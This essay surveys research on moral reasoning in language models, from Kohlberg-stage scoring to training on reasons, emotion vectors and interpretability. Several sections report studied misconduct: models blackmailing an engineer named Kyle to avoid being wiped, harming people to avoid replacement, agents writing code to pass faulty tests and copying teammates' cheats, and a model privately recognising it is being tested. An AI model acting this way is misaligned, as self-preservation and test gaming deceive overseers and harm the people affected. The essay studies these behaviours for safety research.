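In the Defining Issues Test, respondents rank a list of considerations. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, instead had models answer in their own words, as Kohlberg's boys had to. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, the trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: simply asking, telling the model to reason step by step, and telling it to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers from each model to each version, more than 600 in total. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages.

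| Stage | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 thus account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. Model size made little difference. The average stage ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the differences between the three kinds of prompt were not statistically significant. The average varied even less between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

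Some of these figures appear inconsistent. Kasat and colleagues measure the gap between models and people with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, in its usual form, 1 when they do not overlap. The models range from about 0.20 to 0.76 in one chart, but all are above 0.60 in another. Applying the formula to the pooled percentages in the table gives 0.36, although individual models can differ more from the human figures than the pool does. A breakdown by model also shows stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would mean that roughly 98% of all answers were at stages 5 and 6. On any of these figures, the models' answers cluster at much higher stages than people's do.

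The human column is less well supported. The paper attributes it partly to the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, but that survey did not assign anyone to a Kohlberg stage. The column still roughly matches what Kohlberg's own research suggests, since stage 5 never became common among the men he followed.

### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues suggest that models learn to talk like people at the highest stages without having gone through the development that such talk normally reflects, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The likely cause is alignment training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers. Raters tend to like answers that mention rights, dignity and avoiding harm, so a model can get high ratings by using such language in response to any dilemma, whether or not those principles affect what it recommends.

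A language model could well answer moral dilemmas without reasoning about them, but a consistently high stage is poor evidence that it does. A professor of ethics would probably reason at stage 5 or 6 about both Heinz and the lifeboat, and nobody would conclude that she was not reasoning. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems cannot be reasoning about them. But the outputs were not identical. The stage label hardly varied, but it leaves out most of what an answer contains, and the models' choices did vary. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, nearly all followed it in the doctor dilemma, and they were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat.

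The general population is not an obvious comparison group for language models, because most adults have never studied moral philosophy, while the models learn from text that includes a good deal of it. Highly educated people would be a fairer comparison, and newer models score similarly to graduate students on the Defining Issues Test. A model could also reach stage 5 without having spent years at stage 3, just as someone can learn algebra from a textbook without repeating the mistakes of the people who invented it. Such a model would have developed differently from a child, but that difference would not make its reasoning fake.

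Kasat and colleagues found more direct evidence, which they call moral decoupling. Some models, most of all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. If the principles in an answer don't support the choice, they probably didn't produce it. Across all the models, however, justification and choice were strongly associated, and assigning a stage to a choice is itself doubtful, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. The researchers expected principled reasoners to break the rule, so a model that tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy would look decoupled.

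Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) reports that chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same decision in almost every trial, putting human safety above goals such as education or protecting the environment. A user who reads that a decision is very difficult may think the chatbot has deliberated carefully. The pattern is a reason to doubt the difficulty ratings, but it doesn't show they are wrong, because a surgeon might also find a certain kind of choice agonising and make it the same way every time.

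The claim that alignment training is responsible remains untested, because the study included no models without it. Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, as a partial control. They say its moral vocabulary is sparser and its average stage lower, but its average of 5.33 is higher than that of six of the other models, including GPT-4o. They acknowledge that their reasoning may be circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards. Language models also did the scoring, with no human checks, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that these models had the same kind of training and may favour the same phrases.

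The results could come from a model that has learned only the vocabulary of principled reasoning or from one that has learned from human writing to reason in a principled way. To tell which, researchers need cases in which the right vocabulary is not enough.

### Finding the facts that matter

In a test based on the Heinz dilemma, the writer has already picked out everything that matters morally: Heinz's dying wife, the price of the drug and the druggist's refusal. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when nobody does this for the model, comparing six models with people in two experiments.

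The first used 12 published cases, including Heinz's. Models and members of the public answered the same questions about each case: which features matter, how much, why, what follows overall, and what else one would need to know. Then 590 other people read pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each question. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each model, with the human answers set at zero. A score of β means that judges prefer the model's answer to the human one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, a probability of about 58%. No model did significantly worse than people on any question, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

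The second experiment used 12 cases from unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details left in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35, and its chance of beating the human answer fell from 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ from them. Every model still matched the human answers on giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

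Rest calls noticing what matters moral sensitivity, and the Defining Issues Test doesn't measure it because the test lists the considerations. The second experiment suggests that a model, like a person, can be good at moral judgement but weaker at sensitivity. It doesn't show why the scores fell. The new cases contained irrelevant details, but they were also unpublished, so the models may have done better on the old cases because they had seen them in training. The judges may also have responded to style. They did not rate professional philosophers above the public on any question, so either philosophers have no advantage on such cases or these judges could not detect it. Developers have since replaced all six models, and the newer ones may do better.

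Few other researchers have tried anything similar. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. They found only one in which a model had to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information, and only three that tested whether a model can identify when it needs more information before judging. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a standard answer, although reasonable people often disagree about such cases.

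*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, without prescribing a conclusion. Moral philosophers wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as considerations that a good answer should identify or advice that it should avoid. A scoring model checks the reasoning against each criterion. In a trial with reasoning written by experts, good arguments for opposite conclusions scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria do not seem to favour one side. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations and 41.5% on integrating competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs. A model that had learned only to sound principled might show this pattern, because it is easier to list rights and duties than to explain why one outweighs another in a particular case. However,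 training also shapes the written reasoning, which may not record how the model reached its answer.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* accepts that these weaknesses could matter a lot, but argues that recent papers focus so heavily on them that they overlook how capable the models have become at some kinds of moral reasoning.

### Performance and competence

In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others published a paper in *Nature* on what such tests should look for. They distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A student who has memorised the answers to an exam performs well without being competent. Models' training data probably includes most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them,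 so May and his colleagues call for new cases designed to catch a system that guesses what people want to hear.

The paper also calls for testers to vary each case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent system should change its verdict when that detail is added. It should not change its verdict when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday. Models often do change their answers over irrelevant details. In one study the paper cites, some gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

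One can turn this into a measure. Suppose two models each give the accepted verdict on 90 of 100 dilemmas, so their performance is equal. A tester then rewrites every case twice, once with a change that should reverse the verdict and once with a change that shouldn't matter. The first model reverses its verdict after 85 of the relevant changes and 5 of the irrelevant ones. The second reverses its verdict after 50 of the relevant changes and 45 of the irrelevant ones, so its verdicts depend mostly on wording. A computer could do the counting, but somebody has to decide which changes are relevant, and May and his co-authors note that the answer can vary between cultures.

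May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he expects future ones might be. Competence in his sense would answer the charge of ventriloquism, because it requires the considerations to affect the verdict. It would not show that a system has a motive, because the system could base its verdicts on the right considerations without acting on them.

### Condemning an act and helping with it

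*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* looks at judgement and action together. It uses a method called moral dumbfounding, in which psychologists describe an act that breaks a taboo but harms nobody. People usually condemn the act and then struggle to explain why. Many psychologists take this as evidence that such judgements come from a feeling and that the reasons come later.

GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged these acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. As with people, how wrong they called an act depended on how much they said it would bother them, not on how much harm they saw in it. If the models have no feelings, as the researchers assume, then a system can reproduce this pattern from text alone, and finding it in a machine is no evidence of moral feeling. The result doesn't support the view that the models may have feelings either, because one would expect the same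 result whether or not they do.

In a second study, the researchers let GPT-5 act on requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped users carry them out. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly intended harm. The researchers conclude that language models' moral evaluations do not reliably limit what the models do.

This behaviour has a simpler explanation than amoralism, although it resembles that of the amoralist philosophers describe, or of the patient EVR on Roskies's interpretation. A vegetarian waiter may think that eating meat is wrong and still serve steak because he thinks customers should decide for themselves. GPT-5's refusal in the harmful case suggests that something restrained it, and that this restraint depended more on harm and intent than on its own verdicts of "wrong". To find a real amoralist, one would need an act that the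 model judges wrong for anyone to assist but assists anyway.

### Testing a model while it learns

A questionnaire can show which considerations a model ranks highly and how much the ranking changes with new wording, another language or an assigned role. The tests above cannot show development, which is change over time, because they were given to finished models. Kasat and colleagues compared small models with large ones, but a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one. Kohlberg solved the same problem by interviewing the boys from his Chicago study again as they grew up.

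Moral development should be easier to track in a language model, since developers can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. But no published study appears to have given a Kohlberg-based test to a series of checkpoints. One obstacle is that a model early in training can't follow instructions. Even GPT-3, a finished model, needed a simplified prompt before it gave usable answers to the Defining Issues Test. Researchers have therefore looked at what goes on inside the models.

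In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The study tested whether a simple classifier could tell the two sentences in a pair apart at each checkpoint, using only the model's internal activity. Some pairs differed in one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The classifier began to separate these after about 1,000 steps. In other pairs, the moral difference lay in how mild words combined, as when a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The classifier began to separate these only after about 5,000 steps.

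The order resembles a child's progress from reacting to "stealing" as a bad word to asking why somebody stole. But the classifier detects only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to judge anything. Many of the pairs that depend on context also contain clues in single words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the claim about context on a stricter test, which trains a classifier on some kinds of sentence and tests it on another kind that shares almost none of those clue words.

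The same study shows how a single score can miss a change. The classifier's accuracy on the loaded words reached about 95% after about 4,000 steps and stayed there. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much random noise had to be added to the model's internal activity to make the classifier fail. In a separate experiment, one copy of a model received further training on moral stories, another on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on ordinary text. The classifier did equally well on all three, but noise disrupted it more easily in the copy trained on bare statements, where 10 of the 16 layers were fragile, compared with 6 or 7 in the other copies.

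Two other studies bear on where models' moral language comes from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. All seven base models, trained only to predict text, already distinguished five kinds of moral concern, including authority, loyalty and sanctity. Later training selectively changed some of these distinctions. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on questions of value through the later training. Models acquired most of their stances by imitating example answers, and the usual training on people's preferences then barely changed them. Preference training could change them when the preferred and rejected answers differed sharply in the values they expressed. Both results count against a simple version of ventriloquism in which ratings alone teach a model its moral language, though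 neither study measured Kohlberg's stages.

The most thoroughly designed study so far, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), compared the political preferences of 297 checkpoints of one Llama model. The researchers first trained copies to agree with Democratic positions almost always, about half the time or never. They then trained every copy further by three methods, each with 11 mixtures of data. Copies with very different final training could end up with the same preference, so nobody could have worked out how they were trained by questioning the finished models.

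A moral version could test for ventriloquism, in which alignment training adds only moral rhetoric. Researchers would give new pairs of cases to checkpoints from before, during and after alignment training. The relevant facts would be buried in each case, and the two cases in a pair would differ by one detail, either relevant or irrelevant. If training adds only rhetoric, talk of rights and dignity should rise sharply while the models get no better at finding the facts or changing their verdicts for good reasons. If all three improve together, it would be hard to argue that training had changed only the rhetoric.

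Even that experiment would measure only judgement and sensitivity, because a model gives up nothing by answering a question about Heinz. *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics for assessing moral-value reasoning*, a study of university students, likewise says that written answers do not directly assess motivation or conduct. To learn about motivation, researchers have to give each checkpoint a task that is harder to finish if the checkpoint does what it judges right, and then see what it does.

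## Training models on reasons, 2025–2026

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which a model has to give something up to act well. In one, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that someone called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. It can let the wipe go ahead or threaten to expose him. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail, including Claude 4.

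*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to change this. It traces the problem mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not include a model acting on its own with software tools. In situations the training did not cover, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the training had apparently tied good conduct more to the Claude character than to the model as a whole.

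### From good examples to good reasons

The researchers first tried training the model on examples of good conduct. They generated about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which an assistant could reach its goal by doing wrong but does not. The situations closely resembled those in the tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across these tests, and training on the examples reduced this only to 15%.

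They then gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples behaved no better than before, but it explained itself more. In one example, it could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison with a rival system, but it concluded that it should object openly to the comparison and leave the records alone. Training on examples like this reduced misconduct to about 3%.

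In the most efficient training examples, which did not resemble the tests at all, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For instance, the user could reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant acts well in test-like situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
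| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come closest to comparing conduct with reasons, because the assistant does the right thing in both. However, the extra instructions also favoured deferring to people and following rules. The last two rows both use examples that contain reasons, but in one the model learned how to act from discussions of what another person should do. That advice was also written with more care. Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, so advice without it hardly helped.

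The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on examples similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

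Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that act well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", describing how it sets boundaries or handles self-criticism. The researchers suspect that these details matter but say that any stories about a kind AI might have worked as well. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

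### The same acts, taught for different reasons

McDowell's example of the pupil who writes 1,004 after 1,000 shows why examples may not be enough, since any set of good acts can be continued in several ways. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

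The same experiment could be run with wallets. Two models would be trained on the same thousand examples of returned wallets, one after training on documents about how often people are caught and the other after training on documents about what finders owe to owners. If the result with cheese carries over, the models should behave differently when they find a wallet where nobody could be watching. Rewarding moral acts cannot distinguish Anna from Clara in this way.

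Li and colleagues aim to get a model to do "the right thing for the right reasons". They wrote a specification that explains why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models, one older and one newer, on documents about the specification and then on ordinary example conversations. In tests where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, the older model's misconduct fell from 68% to 5% and the newer one's from 54% to 7%. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced misconduct only to 48% in the older model and 14% in the newer one. But with enough of these conversations, the newer model did about as well without the documents, so part of the documents' advantage was that the model needed fewer example conversations.

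The same researchers also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated the rules alone, one added the reasons for them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct, which gives some support both to people who want fuller codes and to those who want models to understand the point of a rule. Reasons were better than subrules at preventing one failure. Training on the rules alone led models to reinterpret their own safety policies as grounds for doing harm. In the older model, adding reasons reduced this misuse from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules reduced it to 12%.

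Moral training thus backfired in one respect, by giving the models rules they could misuse as excuses. It also failed at times to improve conduct beyond the training setting. In *Pedagogical Games*, moral rewards did so only after training on certain kinds of game.

### What better generalisation reveals about a motive

A model that acts well in situations unlike its training has a broader disposition than one that has only learned to recognise a test. We can therefore rule out some narrow explanations of its behaviour, such as a habit of refusing whenever an email mentions an affair, but the results are still consistent with several motives.

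After training on advice, a model facing Kyle's secret wrote that blackmail would violate his privacy and manipulate him. It also wrote that it had to show it deserved trust, and that an AI willing to blackmail people ought to be shut down. Clara could have given the first reason, and Anna could have given the second, because someone who wants to be left running has good cause to look trustworthy. The text doesn't show which reason had more influence, or whether either did, because the model produced this explanation along with its choice.

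The model might also be protecting its self-image, like people who return wallets to avoid feeling like thieves. A model trained on documents about its own character might be honest in order to fit their description of Claude as honest. That is a better motive than fear of being caught, and probably a more dependable one, but it differs from Clara's because the owner's claim would matter only indirectly.

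Researchers could try to separate these motives by changing one thing at a time. They could tell the model that nobody will ever learn what it did, or that its description was a mistake and models of its kind are expected to look after themselves. If it still protected Kyle, concern for him would be a more plausible explanation. If it stopped protecting him when told the description was a mistake, it would resemble someone who values a good self-image.

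### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", where "formal" means official. A person or a model still has to use judgement to apply it, and the revision of 29 October 2026 relies on judgement more openly. The reason stated in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models need to understand human values to judge well in cases their instructions don't cover.

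The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

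These values can conflict. If Anna asks for help writing a message to stall the wallet's owner while she spends the money, faithfulness to what she wants is a reason to help, but care for the owner is a reason not to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such conflicts are frequent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. McDowell would expect any finite set of examples to leave some hard cases open, though better examples could leave fewer.

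Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's principles of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. He regrets that the revision removed a section telling the model to love humanity, which OpenAI had grouped with guidance on style. In its place, the Spec puts more weight on what the user wants. If someone is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model should help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision.

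This resembles the motive of a conscientious adviser who cares about her client's aims and accepts firm limits on how she may serve them. She can have moral motives of her own, but faithfulness to other people's intentions is a moral motive only if she has some reason to think it right. The Spec gives reasons, such as the danger of paternalism. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*) and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

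### Emotion vectors

Models learn more than reasons from human writing. Representing whether a character is angry or ashamed helps a model predict what the character will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its behaviour.

As a language model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character feels it. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave a direction in the space of possible activity, called an emotion vector.

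Suppose the list had only two numbers. If activity averages (5, 3) on stories about guilt and (2, 3) on all the stories, the guilt vector is (3, 0). The first number tends to rise when guilt is involved, and the second doesn't help detect it. Researchers can read the vector by measuring how far the model's activity points in this direction. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity, or subtracting one, and then see what changes.

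The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user mentions having taken a painkiller, the vectors' activity changes with the dose, even when the rest of the sentence stays the same. They also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. By the usual chess formula, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

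Strengthening the "desperate" vector, or weakening the "calm" one, also made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task. Pleasant emotions did not always improve its behaviour, which fits McDowell's view that kindness takes more than gentleness. The unsteered model gently disagreed with a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to keep painting. With a stronger "loving" vector, it told him that he might be painting with extraordinary intuition and encouraged him to treat this as a gift.

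### How much of a moral feeling is this?

Guilt has a trigger, an object and an effect on conduct, and people also feel it. Emotion vectors best capture the effect on conduct, since steering with them changes what the model does. They can change far more behaviour than Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable, which could only take away a robot's weapons.

The trigger is covered less well. The "guilty" vector becomes active when a user says he forgot his mother's birthday, but the guilt is the user's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and found no lasting pattern of activity that amounts to the assistant's own mood. The model can still track each character's emotions, including the assistant's, by looking back over the earlier text. It also has to get the object of the emotion from that text, because the same "guilty" vector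 would represent guilt over a forgotten birthday or a stolen wallet.

The clearest findings about misconduct also concern desperation and calm, which are not moral feelings. To show that a model has something with the role of guilt, researchers would need to show that the vector becomes active because the model judges that it has itself done wrong, and that this activity makes the model more likely to admit the wrong and put it right. Researchers could run such an experiment with present methods.

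Even a positive result would not show that the model feels guilty. The method finds a vector for any emotion the model can write about, and a novelist can describe a murderer's remorse without having killed anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that it would also find vectors for concepts such as hunger and soreness, and few people would infer from this that the model gets hungry. Steering adds evidence that a representation affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model experiences anything. The researchers therefore use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations, and say that these do not imply any subjective experience.

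If a model's states filled every role of a moral feeling, functionalists would say that the model had the feeling, and Schönecker would deny it. Neither side can use the vectors to refute the other, but the vectors do weaken the claim that nothing inside a language model corresponds to its emotional language.

### When one agent cheats

An agent with a moral motive should keep acting on it, at least to some extent, when other agents behave badly. In November 2026, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 experiments on this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents built from six commercial models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could dishonestly write code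 made to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejected cheats also had an effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

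Vaid considers two explanations. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often mentioned that the team had accepted the method before. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, raised the number of agents that cheated with nobody to copy from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The second explanation is that agents may be willing to cheat but not know a method until they see one in a teammate's code.

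Neither explanation accounts for all the results. If agents needed someone else's method, that one sentence should have made little difference, because it supplied none. If they cheated only with permission, they should not have copied cheats marked as rejected. A working cheat shown on its own, as anonymous code, raised cheating only from 4 to 12 agents out of 60. Both influences probably matter, and they suggest different things about motives. An agent that misreads the rules may still care about keeping them, while one that merely lacked a method was not refraining for a moral reason.

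Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning the others. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message pointing out the fault and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. This looks more like an effect of recent context than a lasting change of character.

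People also break rules more readily when they see others do so without consequences, so these results do not by themselves prove that the agents lacked moral motives. Ben might stop handing in wallets if he joined an office where everyone kept them. Still, whatever kept the agents honest when they worked alone was easily displaced, since a single example took them from almost never breaking the rules to almost always breaking them.

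Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It is unclear how much of this was due to Anthropic's training on reasons, which the company has used for its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 presumably had the same sort of training, so some other feature of the model or the task may have mattered more.

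Larger groups of agents show a similar mixture. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a Google DeepMind study in which one agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs accepted and others copied it from a shared library. The technology site tbreak adds that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, auditing the false proofs, warning the others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published after a series of real incidents, points out that agents drawn into such behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat. If so, they used the others' example more as an excuse than as a motive.

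### How far a model's states can be read

The same conduct can come from many different motives, so it would help to see what a model is representing when it acts, and this is now partly possible. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, which a simple detector can pick up while the model works. The word "know" in the title needs care, because the signal may amount to no more than recognising a certain kind of shortcut. If it also carried the judgement that the shortcut is wrong, the model would look more like the amoralist, or like a person who gives in to temptation against their conscience.

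A natural language autoencoder is a newer method for putting a model's internal activity into words. One model describes a pattern of activity, and a second model tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so.

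That is one of the most useful things to find out when asking about motives, because it is equivalent to learning that Anna has seen the camera. It does not prove that she acted because of the camera. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), by the leader of this work at Anthropic, sets out its limits. The team had long aimed for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, but this proved difficult, and it has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving workable, though it is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Lewis Smith and others explain in *A Pragmatic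 Vision for Interpretability*.

The need is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Researchers can sometimes detect that a model is representing a test, a cheat or an emotion, but they cannot yet trace a decision back through everything that contributed to it. They may soon routinely find that a model represented the owner's claim, but it would be much harder to show that the model returned the wallet because of that claim.

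### Upbringing and training

Even if researchers established this about some model, Kantians such as Fedotova would still object that the motive belonged to the model's makers. But the same objection would apply to a child. When Clara was small, her parents made her give back another child's toy, told her how the owner felt, and read her stories about honest people. They chose the examples and the reasons, and she had no say in either. If her honesty is still her own, a model's honesty cannot belong to Anthropic merely because Anthropic chose the examples, the reasons and the stories. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and that a good upbringing teaches them which acts are fine before they understand why. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations and explanations seemed to work best together.

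Anyone who accepts Clara's motive and rejects the model's must therefore identify a difference between upbringing and training. One possible difference is that Clara was already someone with wishes of her own. She wanted to keep the toy and had to weigh that wish against what her parents told her. A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue the speech of a saint or a swindler equally well, and neither voice is more its own than the other. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the trained model to an author writing a character called Claude. On that picture, training selects which character the model writes and does not improve the character of anyone who already existed.

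There is some evidence that the model is only acting. Anthropic's models give different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as an actor would if asked about Hamlet's opinions and her own. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But someone who begins by playing a part can come to have that character. Callard's aspirants begin by acting on reasons they do not fully have, and a newborn baby has no settled character either. If the gap closed, and the model kept to its values under other names and in bad company, it would be harder to insist that it was only acting.

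A second difference is that a child can check what she is told. If Clara's parents had said that other children don't mind losing their toys, she would soon have seen a child who did. The models trained on cheese took on a love of bargains or of America, depending on which documents they were given, and had no way to check which reason was better. People can be indoctrinated in the same way, and we then hesitate to call their convictions their own. Language models do have something to check against, since they have learned a great deal about what hurts people from human writing. Researchers could test whether they use it by training one model on good reasons for a set of good acts and another on bad reasons for the same acts. If the models adopted both sets of reasons equally readily, the training would look like indoctrination, but if they adopted the bad reasons less readily, the model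 would be contributing some judgement of its own.

Control is the hardest difference to explain away, and it already troubled some compatibilists. Parents gradually lose their power over a child's values, whereas a developer can retrain a model whenever it likes, and OpenAI's Spec requires its models to support correction and shutdown. Yet accepting correction is compatible with having values. A new doctor may let a senior colleague overrule her because she cares about the patient and knows she could be wrong, or only because she wants to keep her job. A model could accept oversight for either kind of reason, and developers have good reason to want the first kind, since it should last longer when oversight weakens.

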